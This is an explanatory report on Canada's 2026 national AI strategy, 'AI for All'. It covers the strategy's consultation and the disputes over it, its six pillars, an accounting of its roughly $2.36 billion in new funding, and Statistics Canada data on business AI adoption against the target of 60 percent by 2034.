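# AI for All: Canada's 2026 national artificial intelligence strategy

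## What is AI for All, and how did it come about?

AI for All is Canada's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). Prime Minister Mark Carney launched it on 4 June 2026 at Toronto General Hospital. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that leads the strategy, published the text. The government promises legislation, spending programs and computing infrastructure over five years, with part of the money coming from earlier budgets. The strategy is a plan, not a law, so Parliament has to pass the bills separately. The minister in charge is Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister of artificial intelligence. An advisory body, the National Council on AI, followed on 2 October 2026.

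The government's starting point is that Canadian researchers did much of the early work on modern AI, yet Canada is "among the slowest countries to adopt AI at scale", according to the Prime Minister's launch release.

Adoption here means that people and organisations put AI to use. The business adoption rate is the share of businesses that tell Statistics Canada, the national statistics agency, that they used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past 12 months. ISED's strategy document, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, puts the rate at 12 percent for the year to mid-2025. Compute means the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI models. Engineers often measure it by the electric power it draws, which is why the strategy mentions megawatts. Sovereignty means control over that computing. ISED wants it to run under Canadian authority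 and law, so that no foreign government can restrict it or take it away. A data centre in Ontario that an American cloud company owns and operates would add to the compute in Canada but might not meet that test.

### The 2017 strategy and the new ministry

The Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 2017 was the first national AI strategy in the world, according to CIFAR's *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy*. CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, ran the first phase with $125 million from the 2017 federal budget. It focused mainly on people, creating research posts called the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs to draw leading scientists to Canadian universities and keep them there. It also worked with three National AI Institutes: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton.

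A second phase, from 2021 to 2031, added help for businesses and work on technical standards. ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists $443.8 million for it from the 2021 budget and $174 million from the 2024 Fall Economic Statement. Close to half of the 2021 money, $208 million, still went to CIFAR's talent and research programs.

Critics say the research never turned into enough Canadian business. At a House of Commons committee in December 2025, Conservative MP Kelly DeRidder cited expert witnesses who said Ottawa had implemented "nothing" from the 2017 strategy, as Global News reported in *Ottawa’s ‘refreshed’ AI strategy delayed to next year, minister says* (2025). That is literally wrong, since the institutes exist and the program supports more than 125 research chairs. But DeRidder was mostly complaining about commercialisation, and ISED largely agrees with her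 on that. In its strategy document, ISED describes the path from Canadian research to market as too thin, with other countries capturing too much of the result.

Carney created the AI ministry on 13 May 2025 and made Evan Solomon its first minister. Until then the industry minister had been mainly responsible for AI, and an earlier government's bill to regulate it had lapsed before the spring election. Solomon, a former journalist, had first won a seat in Parliament two weeks before his appointment, according to The Canadian Press in *Former journalist Evan Solomon named first-ever federal AI minister* (2025). He told Global News that the 2017 strategy was "vertical", a plan for one research field, and argued that generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) had since made AI "horizontal", a matter for nearly every department and industry.

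### The consultation of October 2025

In September 2025 Solomon named an AI Strategy Task Force and announced a 30-day "national sprint" to gather advice. From 1 to 31 October, the public could answer an online survey of 26 questions on eight themes, ranging from research talent to security. More than 11,300 people and organisations took part and gave about 64,600 answers, according to *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy*, the summary ISED released in February 2026. ISED calls this the largest public consultation in its history. The 28 task force members delivered 32 reports, and nearly 300 other papers and letters arrived outside the survey.

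The respondents chose themselves, so these results are not equivalent to an opinion poll. Of the 1,860 who named a sector, 35 percent worked in IT, technology or cybersecurity. Of the roughly 3,100 who gave their organisation's location, 39 percent were in Ontario and only 7.6 percent in Québec, the second most populous province.

ISED found respondents divided between optimism about AI's potential and concern about its risks. Many wanted Canadian-controlled computing, support for Canadian firms, AI education from school onwards, and technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. Many also warned of an AI bubble, job losses and environmental harm from data centres. Some asked for fairly tough regulation, including strict liability laws, independent audits and penalties for breaking the rules on generative AI.

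The task force wrote more about execution, pressing for faster government procurement, quicker immigration for AI specialists, and better access to capital and domestic data centres. Several of its members' ideas are recognisable in the final strategy. For example, some reports proposed trust labels for AI products, and the government has since promised a Canada Trusted AI Certification program. The strategy's key actions do not include strict liability, which the public respondents had raised.

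It is harder to tell how many people held each of these views. ISED sorted the answers with a survey tool and language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and human reviewers checked the categories. ISED reports that the system sorted answers correctly at least 90 percent of the time. But it did not publish the prompts or explain how it judged success, and it gave no numbers for its main findings, as BetaKit pointed out in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*.

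BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, then did its own keyword count of the published answers. In *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, it reported finding language about economic benefits in 35.6 percent of entries and language about harms in 34.6 percent. Environmental harms came up in 27 percent and productivity in 21 percent. This method is crude because it treats the word "privacy" as a sign of concern even where a respondent thinks the worry is overblown. It measures what people wrote about more than what they wanted. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that the public's main request was faster adoption.

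In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) compared the 32 task force reports with ISED's account of them and concluded that the department had obscured the experts' disagreements. In Geist's reading, the experts saw slow government decisions as part of Canada's problem, and some thought that reliance on grants shielded firms from the market. They also disagreed about regulation, although the official summary makes trust and safety look settled. Some wanted rules quickly, while others feared that broad rules would slow Canadian firms and barely affect foreign ones.

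Geist used ChatGPT and Perplexity to summarise the reports, so the comparison was between two sets of machine summaries. But Jaxson Khan, a former ISED policy advisor who read some of the reports, had a similar impression. He wrote on LinkedIn that the diagnosis was often "remarkably consistent" but the prescriptions were not. To its credit, ISED posted the raw survey data and every task force report. As Teresa Scassa observed in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, nobody could have checked ISED's summary without them.

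Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, separately objected to the general consensus around certification, audits and AI literacy that ISED described in its conclusion. Scassa argued that these tools come close to self-regulation without a legal framework behind them, and that the consensus was conveniently close to the government's existing direction. The suspicion was plausible, since Solomon had said soon after taking office that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation".

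Others objected to the process from the start. The Centre for Free Expression joined 40 other organisations and more than 120 individuals in an open letter against the sprint (*CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation*, 2025). The signatories wanted the government to move the deadline to 2 February 2026 and make the task force more representative. In a Canadian Press story carried by Darpan Magazine, Scassa said the task force was "skewed towards industry voices". It initially had no Black member, and the government added a Black law student only after a group of Black scholars wrote to complain.

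In practice, the task force got extra time, since its reports did not appear until February, but the public did not. Some of the critics boycotted the official process and ran a rival People's Consultation on AI, which sent 65 submissions to Carney and two ministers on 30 March 2026, as Future of Good reported in *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026). That is far fewer than the official consultation's 11,300, although some of the 65 came out of group discussions.

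### Five months late

The strategy was slow to appear after the hurried consultation. In September 2025 Solomon had promised it by the end of the year, "almost two years ahead of schedule". In December he told the parliamentary committee that it would come in the new year, but did not explain the delay. BetaKit reported that the government needed time to absorb the submissions.

The next target was the first quarter of 2026. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *New AI strategy is ‘ready to go’ but delayed by world events* that on 31 March, the last day of that quarter, Solomon said the strategy was "ready to go" but that other issues and parliamentary business had delayed it. On 4 May he gave a different explanation, which Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Solomon says new federal AI strategy will track impact on jobs*. He said AI's effects kept shifting and he was still consulting labour leaders, environmentalists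 and young people. These accounts don't fit together very well, though a finished draft can be reopened.

Meanwhile, people in the field were finding it harder to plan. Julien Billot, who runs Scale AI, a federally backed group that funds AI projects in industry, told Global News, "We are still waiting for the signal." The government released AI for All on 4 June. Geist (2026) felt it was still "AI Strategy 1.0", with the specifics on law and policy left for a second version.

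### What the strategy contains

The strategy has six pillars, which ISED groups under trust, opportunity and sovereignty. Each pillar contains a long list of actions, and one example from each is given below.

1. Protecting Canadians and safeguarding democracy (trust): $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the federal body that researches AI risks and evaluates AI models.
2. Empowering Canadians (opportunity): a National AI Literacy Initiative, with free entry-level training for anyone in the country.
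3. Powering AI adoption for shared prosperity (opportunity): $500 million more for the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative, through which regional development agencies help businesses use AI and bring AI products to market.
4. Building the Canadian sovereign AI foundation (sovereignty): a public supercomputer for researchers and for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs).
5. Scaling Canadian champions (sovereignty): a $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund that can buy shares in promising AI companies.
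6. Building trusted partnerships and global alliances (trust): more members and more joint work for the Sovereign Technology Alliance, which Canada and Germany launched in February 2026.

One argument is supposed to connect all this. People will not use a technology they think is dangerous, so privacy law, online safety law and the testing of AI models have to come first. ISED summarizes this as "Trust makes adoption possible." Adoption then raises productivity, but the gains could easily end up outside Canada if Canadian firms rent foreign models on foreign servers and Canadian workers lack the skills for the new jobs. The government's response combines opportunity, through training and business support to spread the benefits, with sovereignty, through domestic infrastructure and companies to keep them in Canada.

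In the launch speech, which the Prime Minister of Canada's office published as *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*, Carney described the sovereignty part as a fixed order of preference: build in Canada where possible, partner with like-minded allies where not, and buy from abroad only after exhausting both. The written strategy is looser, as its "build-partner-buy" approach allows the government to partner or buy "when appropriate".

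The weakest step in the argument is probably the first, that low trust and low literacy hold back AI adoption. ISED calls them "the binding constraints", based on a 47-country survey by University of Melbourne researchers and KPMG, in which Canada came 44th for AI training and literacy and 42nd for trust. This is plausible for individuals, although a ranking cannot show that distrust keeps people from using AI. For businesses, ISED's own evidence suggests a different obstacle. Among firms that have not adopted AI, 78 percent report that they do not see how it would benefit their goods or services, and a better privacy law will do little to change that. ISED recognises this "translation problem" and offers practical help under the third pillar, so the plan does not depend entirely on trust, even if its central slogan suggests that it does.

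Language and culture come under the second pillar. The government will work on the adoption of tools that protect and promote French, in Québec and in francophone communities elsewhere. It also commits to making AI systems within the federal government perform equally well in both official languages, which is easier to test. The single key action for Indigenous peoples is support for Indigenous-led AI projects that strengthen culture and language, building on existing programs at Canadian Heritage, the National Research Council and Mila. ISED also refers to Indigenous self-determination over how AI is built and used. The strategy gives no dollar amount for either the French or the Indigenous commitment, but the same part of it provides $50 million for a program to help artists and other creators use AI.

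The main targets, with the dates that the strategy document attaches to them, are these:

| Target | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Business adoption of AI rises from 12 to 60 percent | 2034 |
| Up to 250,000 new jobs through AI adoption | 2031 |
| Up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements for young Canadians | 2031 |
| A 3 percent rise in GDP, or nearly $200 billion, from labour productivity | None |
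| AI literacy content reaches 1 million entry-level post-secondary students | None |
| AI training for more than 3,000 school educators | None |
| Access to trusted AI agents (software that carries out tasks for its user) for all post-secondary students | None |
| A world-leading public supercomputer | 2031 |
| 850 megawatts of compute through partnerships still under negotiation at the launch | 2030 |
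| Canada CIFAR AI Chairs rise from 130 to nearly 200 | None |

The goal for school educators has already changed. When Solomon launched the literacy initiative in Edmonton in September 2026, the new goal was more than 50,000, according to Friesen (2026) in *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*.

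## What does the strategy cost, and how much of the money is new?

The strategy document doesn't give a total cost, but ten of its commitments have dollar figures and appear to be new investment. They add up to $2.36 billion.

| Commitment | $ million | Form | Earlier program or money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute Access Fund | 700 | Subsidy for firms' computing bills | Tops up $300 million |
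| Regional AI Initiative | 500 | Repayable funding | Tops up $200 million |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | 500 | Growth capital, sometimes for shares | None |
| First AI mission, on health | 200 | Not specified | None |
| Commercialization at the National AI Institutes | 130 | Program funding | $60 million in 2021 |
| Health Sector Data Space | 100 | Program funding | None |
| VITAL, a hospital data platform | 100 | Program funding | Expands an existing platform |
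| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 | Funding for a federal body | Expands the institute |
| Creative Technology Program | 50 | Not specified | None |
| CanCode, digital skills for children | 30 | Funding for non-profits | Renewed in April 2026 |
| **Total** | **2,360** | | |

This is close to the $2.3 billion in new and expanded funding that a government spokesperson gave reporters, according to a news story reposted by FIPA, a privacy group in British Columbia. BetaKit gave the same figure in *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details*. The Globe and Mail reported "more than $2.3-billion in new spending" in a story that CFA reposted as *Ottawa’s AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups* (2026). Global Government Forum more cautiously reported "more than C$2bn" for a range of new and already-announced measures in *Canada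 publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026).

iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa's New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) gives a higher total, $2.9 billion, because it includes $500 million for LIFT, a lending program at the Business Development Bank of Canada, a federal bank for entrepreneurs. But LIFT dates from April, as Hemmadi and Osman (2026) point out in *Canada's new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth*, so it shouldn't count as new in June. The $30 million for CanCode isn't new either, because the government had already renewed that program for two years in its spring economic update. Leaving out CanCode as well brings the total down to $2.33 billion.

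In the table, $1.51 billion of the new money, or 64 percent, enlarges or renews existing programs. The other $850 million goes to new ones, mainly the Tech Growth Fund and the health mission. Relying on existing programs isn't necessarily a weakness, since they already have staff and application forms. Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a group that promotes policy ideas from entrepreneurs, told the Globe that founders already can't find their way through more than 130 federal innovation programs.

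### The $350 million in Carney's speech

At the launch, Carney promised "nearly $350 million" to expand the three National AI Institutes, increase AI research and recruit talent. This figure isn't in the strategy document. There, ISED lists $130 million for commercialization at the institutes and gives no cost for raising the number of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs to nearly 200.

The $350 million most likely includes the $130 million. That would leave about $220 million for chairs, research and recruitment, which is near what the field had requested. According to Hemmadi and Osman, CIFAR and the institutes proposed $186 million in July 2025 to expand the chairs program. Hemmadi and McIntyre (2026) report in *Canada’s new AI strategy includes $500M fund to back key firms* that the whole package, including business support and a new venture fund, came to $434 million.

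On this reading, the new money would rise to about $2.6 billion, or $2.7 billion with no overlap. Neither figure is very close to the spokesperson's $2.3 billion. Perhaps some of the $350 million was already in the budget, since the second phase of the 2017 strategy runs until 2031. Some of the $130 million may also have been budgeted already, because *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage*, a Government of Canada briefing note for Question Period in Parliament, refers to earlier multi-year funding for the institutes' commercialization work, starting in 2025-26.

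### The older money

The strategy also draws on much larger sums from earlier announcements:

- more than $2 billion for compute
- $1.75 billion to stimulate venture capital
- $1.7 billion to attract talent
- $500 million in LIFT financing
- $159 million for protecting intellectual property
- $50 million for the Job Bank, the federal job-search service

Together with the ten new commitments, this comes to about $8.5 billion, a little over a quarter of which is new money. Not all of that total is for AI, however, because the venture capital and talent programs also serve other fields.

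 It would be wrong, in other words, to read the $8.5 billion as Canada's spending on AI.

ISED labels most of this money as existing or as coming from Budget 2025, but it says only that Canada "will invest" the $30 million for CanCode.

The compute money is the easiest to count twice. The government committed $2 billion over five years from 2024-25 in Budget 2024, according to the OECD's entry on the *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026). That money covers private data centres, public supercomputing and the original Compute Access Fund. Budget 2025 provided $925.6 million over five years for public AI infrastructure, but the accounting body CPA Ontario noted that $800 million of it came from funds the government had previously set aside, so only about $126 million was new. If the $800 million came out of the 2024 commitment, which seems likely, the two budgets together provide about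 $2.13 billion, not $2.93 billion. That would also explain ISED's phrase "more than $2 billion".

This older money pays for the public supercomputer, one of the strategy's most prominent promises. The government opened applications to build it on 15 April 2026, seven weeks before the strategy's launch, with funding from Budgets 2024 and 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026).

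Two other sources of support have no set dollar amount for AI. The strategy allows the Canada Strong Fund, a new sovereign wealth fund, to invest in "emerging national champions". The government plans to seed the fund with $25 billion over three years, according to the *Spring Economic Update 2026*, but its mandate covers the whole economy and requires market-rate returns. ISED also points businesses to existing tax breaks for research and investment, which reduce government revenue but are not included in the totals above. In the 2025 election, the Liberals promised smaller businesses a tax rebate worth 20 percent of their AI adoption expenses, but Hemmadi and Osman found no sign of it in the strategy.

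### Grants, loans and shares

About $1 billion of the $2.36 billion could eventually return to the government. Firms must repay what they receive from the Regional AI Initiative, which provides between $125,000 and $5 million depending on the province and the project, according to Hemmadi and McIntyre. The Tech Growth Fund can take shares in companies, a change for a government that has typically given startups grants or loan-like financing. The fund's final cost depends on how those companies perform. LIFT also provides financing, but its $500 million is not included in the total for new money.

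The $700 million for compute is a subsidy, and the government won't get it back. That leaves $660 million for everything else, including $400 million for the three health items.

The three business funds get 72 percent of the new money and the Safety Institute gets 2 percent, which is a little awkward for a strategy that puts trust first. Still, spending is a poor measure of how seriously the government takes the trust agenda, because much of it consists of laws, which are cheap to pass, although enforcing them will cost more.

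### How large is it?

ISED gives no time span for any of the ten sums. BetaKit reported that a senior official told reporters the government expects most of the strategy's outcomes by 2031. Spread evenly, $2.36 billion would be $472 million a year over the five years to 2031, or $295 million a year over the eight years to the 2034 adoption target.

The older items are spread over very different periods. Budget 2025 provided $750 million over three years for early growth-stage firms, according to the law firm Miller Thomson, while $1 billion of the talent money runs over 13 years, according to ISED. That averages $250 million a year for the firms and about $77 million a year for talent.

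The strategy's new money is roughly three times what Canada's earlier AI plans received. The 2017 strategy received $125 million, and its second phase received $443.8 million in 2021 and another $174 million in 2024, for a total of about $743 million. But those plans mainly paid for research and talent and had no equity fund, so I think it is fairer to leave out the Regional AI Initiative and the Tech Growth Fund. Without them, the new strategy has $1.36 billion, or 1.8 times the earlier total.

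 The smaller ratio leaves out money that the government may recover.

AI spending can also be compared with spending on other federal strategies. The *Spring Economic Update 2026* puts existing and new federal investment from 2025 to 2031 at $7.7 billion for the defence industry, $6.9 billion for the auto sector, $5 billion for critical minerals and $3.7 billion for nature. A similar count for AI, including compute and LIFT, comes to about $5 billion, level with critical minerals. The comparison is rough because the update's figures include some tax measures and part of the compute money dates from 2024-25.

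### From Budget 2025 to Budget 2026

Budget 2025 came out on 4 November 2025, seven months before the strategy. It gave Solomon the power to negotiate data-centre deals and allowed the $45 billion Canada Infrastructure Bank to invest in data centres. But The Logic (2025) reported that the government would not yet commit significant sums of its own to them.

The government went further a year later in Budget 2026, which Finance Minister François-Philippe Champagne tabled on 5 November 2026. The budget proposes to back 500 megawatts of domestic computing capacity, according to NetNewsLedger's *Budget 2026 puts sovereign AI computing at the centre* (2026). That equals 59 percent of the 850 megawatts under negotiation when the strategy came out. Financial backing can cost much less than paying for construction, so the capacity figure is a poor guide to the cost to taxpayers. The budget also proposes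 money for digital regulation and AI governance, which the strategy had left mostly unfunded.

The largest addition is for the government's own use of AI. Pringle (2026) reports in *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* that Ottawa plans to spend $1 billion on AI in federal departments and services. The strategy promised faster procurement of AI for government but included no budget for it. The $1 billion equals 42 percent of the strategy's new money. The government is also cutting the public service by 10 percent by 2029, so unions may well see the spending and the cuts as connected.

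ISED had also promised that by Budget 2026 the Department of Finance would explore ways to encourage Canadians to reinvest their gains from successful tech companies in new AI startups. The budget introduced a Canada Growth Incentive for entrepreneurs who had wanted an answer to an American program, according to *Tech CEOs and investors get big tax breaks in a Liberal budget* (McIntyre, 2026). The incentive looks like a response to the same lobbying. Whether it meets the promise depends on whether investors have to put their gains into new companies to benefit, since a lower tax bill alone would let them spend the money elsewhere.

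For businesses more generally, Department of Finance Canada's *Budget 2026* (2026) includes a "Productivity Mega Deduction". The strategy had pointed firms to the previous year's Productivity Super-Deduction.

AI remains a small part of federal spending. The budget proposes $142.1 billion in new spending, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CanCon, espionage and Trudeau's archives* (2026). The strategy's entire $2.36 billion would be 1.7 percent of that.

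### What the government has handed out

Ottawa has not always spent what it promised technology firms. Hemmadi and Osman report that in February 2024 it gutted its last program for buying from innovative companies, after departments consistently failed to meet their spending obligations.

By 12 May 2026, the government had awarded $66 million, or 22 percent, of the Compute Access Fund's original $300 million to 44 projects (Government of Canada, 2026). The average award was $1.5 million. The fund was oversubscribed, which suggests that slow approvals or weak applications were holding it back more than a lack of money. At the same average, the extra $700 million could pay for about 470 more projects, but only if officials can approve them much faster.

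Plans for data centres were at an earlier stage. The government's call for large projects closed on 15 February 2026 with more than 160 proposals, which officials then had to evaluate, according to the Government of Canada briefing note. At the launch, a senior official said only that details of the Tech Growth Fund would follow in the coming months. The literacy initiative, which had no budget of its own in the strategy, received $13 million in September.

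## How far behind is Canada in using AI, and can 60 percent of businesses adopt it by 2034?

ISED promised to raise business adoption of AI "from 12 percent today to 60 percent by 2034", but the 12 percent figure was a year old when the strategy launched on 4 June 2026. Eight days earlier, Statistics Canada's *Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, second quarter 2026* (2026) had put the rate at 19.2 percent.

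The 60 percent target looks fairly reachable. If adoption keeps growing as it did last year, Canada will get there in about 2032. The benefit is less clear, because a business counts as an adopter however little it uses AI, and Canadian studies haven't yet found that adoption makes firms more productive.

### How Statistics Canada measures adoption

Both figures come from the Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, an online questionnaire that Statistics Canada ran every quarter. In the spring of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the agency asked businesses whether they had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months. The survey uses a random sample of establishments with employees, spread across regions, industries and size classes, and weights the answers to represent all employers. It excludes self-employed people without staff.

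The 12 percent figure is rounded from 12.2 percent in Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2025). The agency contacted 21,357 businesses in April and early May 2025, and fewer than half (9,103) responded. The rate could be too high if businesses that use AI were more likely to complete an online survey. Most of the questions were about other topics, such as costs and tariffs, which makes a large bias less likely.

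Each summer, Statistics Canada also asked a separate sample of businesses about their plans to use AI over the next 12 months. Its *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2025) covers the first two years, and HCAMag's *Canadian employers remain optimistic about 12-month outlook* (2026) reports the third.

| Percent of businesses | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
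| Used AI in the past 12 months (spring) | 6.1 | 12.2 | 19.2 |
| Plan to use AI in the next 12 months (summer) | 10.6 | 14.5 | 25.2 |
| Have no plans to use AI (summer) | 71.8 | 66.7 | 52.7 |

Actual use has exceeded earlier plans both times. In summer 2025, 14.5 percent of businesses planned to use AI, and by the following spring 19.2 percent had used it. The samples contain different businesses, and Statistics Canada's *Analysis on expected use of artificial intelligence by businesses in Canada* (2024) warns against comparing them directly. Still, 25.2 percent now plan to use AI, which is a reason to expect another sizeable rise in 2027.

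Nobody will be able to check this with the same survey, because Statistics Canada ended it after the summer 2026 round, two months into a strategy whose main target depends on it. A new program, TechStat, will publish business statistics on AI from 2027. If its questions or sample differ, the measured adoption rate could jump or fall without any change in what businesses do. Ideally, the agency would run the old question alongside the new ones for a year.

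### Which businesses use AI?

AI adoption varies widely by industry. According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 42.3 percent of businesses in information and cultural industries used AI in the year to spring 2026, as did 40.4 percent in finance and insurance. The share was 9.2 percent in construction, 7.9 percent in wholesale trade and 4.5 percent in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting.

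AI use isn't growing equally fast in all the leading industries. In finance, it rose by about 10 percentage points in a year, but in professional, scientific and technical services, which includes law firms, accountants and engineers, it rose only from 31.7 to 32.4 percent. That is surprising for an industry whose work is largely text and calculation. It could be a sampling fluke or an early sign of a plateau, and one more survey result would have helped to tell which.

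Business size affects AI use less than the strategy's emphasis on SMEs might suggest. Among businesses with 100 or more employees, 27.8 percent used AI, compared with 19.9 percent of those with one to four. Both rates are above the national average of 19.2 percent, so businesses with 5 to 99 employees must on average be below it. This may be because a two-person consultancy can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while a firm with 50 employees has to handle training, data and security without an IT department.

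Adoption was highest among businesses three to ten years old (25.0 percent) and lowest among those more than 20 years old (15.0 percent). Urban businesses were about twice as likely as rural ones to use AI (21.0 percent against 9.9 percent), and both rates have tripled since 2024.

These rates give every business equal weight, so a corner shop counts as much as a bank. Weighting businesses by number of employees would probably give a higher rate, since large employers use AI more.

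### Is Canada really behind other countries?

The gap looks widest in ISED's figures for small and medium-sized firms. ISED reports that about 8 percent of these firms in Canada have adopted AI, compared with 18 percent in France, 26 percent in Germany and 29 to 42 percent in the Nordic countries, but it gives no source beside these figures.

The 8 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the 12 percent figure, because ISED also writes that micro, small and medium-sized enterprises make up 99 percent of Canadian businesses. If 8 percent of them used AI, the national rate could not exceed 9 percent even if every large company used it. The 8 percent must therefore come from another survey or an earlier year, or leave out the smallest firms. It is too low for Canada in 2026, when even among businesses with one to four employees, nearly 20 percent used AI.

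The European figures are close to those for 2025 from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, which put Denmark at 42 percent and the EU as a whole at 20 percent. But Eurostat's headline rates cover all enterprises with at least 10 workers, including large ones. They also count AI used for any business purpose, such as bookkeeping, while Statistics Canada asks only about AI used to produce goods or deliver services. Eurostat's broader question probably exaggerates Canada's lag. The 10-worker threshold matters less, because the smallest Canadian businesses use AI at about the average rate.

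On these numbers, Canada in spring 2026 was roughly where the EU average had been a year earlier. Denmark is more than 20 points ahead, and a difference in wording is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

The United States is harder to compare because the US Census Bureau asks about AI use in the previous two weeks, which gives a lower rate than asking about a whole year. In late 2025 it also changed its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the reported rate rose from about 10 to about 17 percent. Canada's 12.2 percent from earlier that year doesn't look especially low beside either figure. A new questionnaire could also shift Canada's reported rate.

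ISED ranks Canada 15th in the world for individual use of AI, at 37 percent. The ranking appears to come from Microsoft, which estimates how many working-age people use generative AI, starting from data on the use of its own products. Because it counts people, who often use free tools at home, it isn't comparable to the share of businesses using AI in production. It does suggest that Canadians are fairly quick to try AI. *From Hype to Output* (Wyonch, 2026), a paper for the C.D. Howe Institute think tank, likewise describes Canadians as among the world's most frequent users of generative AI, but business adoption as still uneven and limited.

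### Why do businesses hold back?

In summer 2025, about two-thirds of Canadian businesses had no plans to use AI in the next 12 months. Statistics Canada asked only these businesses why, and 78.1 percent of them, or 52 percent of all businesses, said AI was "not relevant" to their goods or services. Much smaller shares mentioned a lack of knowledge about AI (11.3 percent), privacy or security (8.1 percent) or expense (4.7 percent). ISED bases its main explanation for low adoption, the "translation problem", on the 78 percent figure, but describes it slightly differently, as the share of non-adopting firms that see no benefit for what they sell.

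A roofer who answers "not relevant" may have looked at AI and correctly concluded that it can't lay shingles, or may never have considered using it to prepare quotes. ISED assumes that the second case is common. The survey can't confirm this, partly because the questionnaire for Statistics Canada's *Canadian Survey on Business Conditions, third quarter of 2026* (2026) offers "not relevant" as an alternative to the other reasons. A business that picks it gives no further explanation, so someone who knows little about AI can tick "not relevant" without reporting that lack of knowledge.

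The best evidence for ISED's reading is that the share of all businesses that had no plans to use AI and considered it irrelevant fell from 52 to 42 percent in a single year. Far fewer businesses were without plans, although HCAMag reports that 79.1 percent of those without them in summer 2026 still called AI irrelevant. Businesses' products can't have changed that much in a year, so many had presumably been wrong about AI or had been waiting for better tools.

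Distrust seems to be a smaller obstacle overall, although it matters for some businesses. In spring 2026, Statistics Canada asked all businesses what limits their use of AI. Cybersecurity or privacy was the most common specific concern, at 13.4 percent, followed by cost at 10.6 percent, while 23.0 percent reported no barriers. Concern about cybersecurity or privacy rose to 30.0 percent among businesses with 100 or more employees and 26.4 percent among those in health care and social assistance. Clearer privacy rules could help these businesses more than others.

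Such answers are hard to interpret because the industry that uses AI most also reports the most concerns. In information and cultural industries, 30.9 percent reported privacy or security concerns and 23.6 percent cited cost. People tend to discover a technology's problems by using it, so non-users may report fewer concerns just because they haven't got far enough to worry.

The Bank of Canada (2026) asked business leaders about AI in December 2025 and found that personal use was widespread but use in production was limited. Inexperience with AI therefore doesn't fully explain why businesses use it so little. Someone who drafts emails with a chatbot still has to work out how to change a production line or a claims department to use AI.

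That kind of change takes investment, a long-standing weakness in Canada. The Business Data Lab (2026), a research group at the Canadian Chamber of Commerce, reports that investment per worker remains well below the level in the United States and many other rich countries. Businesses also favour replacing old equipment over buying things that would make them more productive. TD Economics, the research arm of a large bank, also points to weak investment in intangibles (assets such as software and data), small firm size and fragmented markets. Firm size matters because a tool that saves 2 percent of costs is worth much more to a company with 5,000 employees than to one with 20.

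Earlier digital investment also predicts adoption. Statistics Canada's *Artificial intelligence adoption and productivity in Canadian firms* (2026) summarises a study by Jiang Li and Huju Liu, who used surveys from 2019 and 2021. Holding other characteristics constant, firms that used data analytics were 15.0 percentage points more likely to adopt AI, and firms with advanced robotics were 8.1 points more likely. Staff training in information technology, cloud computing and research spending were each associated with a 2 to 3 point higher likelihood. These associations may not be causal, because ambitious managers may both buy analytics software and adopt AI. The link has probably weakened since then, because chatbots require much less preparation than the AI of 2019.

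There is less direct evidence on management. In spring 2026, 21.6 percent of the businesses using AI had trained their executives in it, and 32.0 percent had trained other employees. Most had made no changes to training or staffing. This could reflect poor management, or tools that are easy enough to use without training.

### Can the rate reach 60 percent by 2034?

Raising business adoption from 12 to 60 percent in nine years requires an increase of 5.3 percentage points a year, or compound growth of about 20 percent. Adoption has been rising faster than that, by 6.1 points in the year to spring 2025 and 7.0 points in the year to spring 2026. Reaching 60 percent from 19.2 percent in the remaining eight years requires 5.1 points a year, or 15 percent compound growth.

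New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling, so neither a straight line nor constant percentage growth is very realistic. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the ratio of adopters to those who have yet to adopt grows by the same factor every year. Assuming every business eventually adopts AI, this ratio was 12.2 to 87.8 in 2025 and 19.2 to 80.8 in 2026, a rise of 71 percent.

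The result depends on the ceiling assumed for adoption. All these projections start from the 2026 reading, and the three S-curves continue the growth between the 2025 and 2026 readings.

| Assumption | First spring at or above 60 percent |
| --- | --- |
| 5.1 points a year, the minimum needed | 2034 |
| 7.0 points a year, as in 2025–26 | 2032 |
| S-curve, all businesses eventually adopt | 2030 |
| S-curve, 70 percent eventually adopt | 2031 |
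| S-curve, 50 percent eventually adopt | Never |

Three readings are far too few to fit such a curve with confidence, and growth is already slowing. Assuming a ceiling of 100 percent, the ratio of businesses that use AI to those that don't rose by 114 percent in the first year and 71 percent in the second. But growth could slow much further without endangering the target, because the ratio needs to rise by only 26 percent a year from here.

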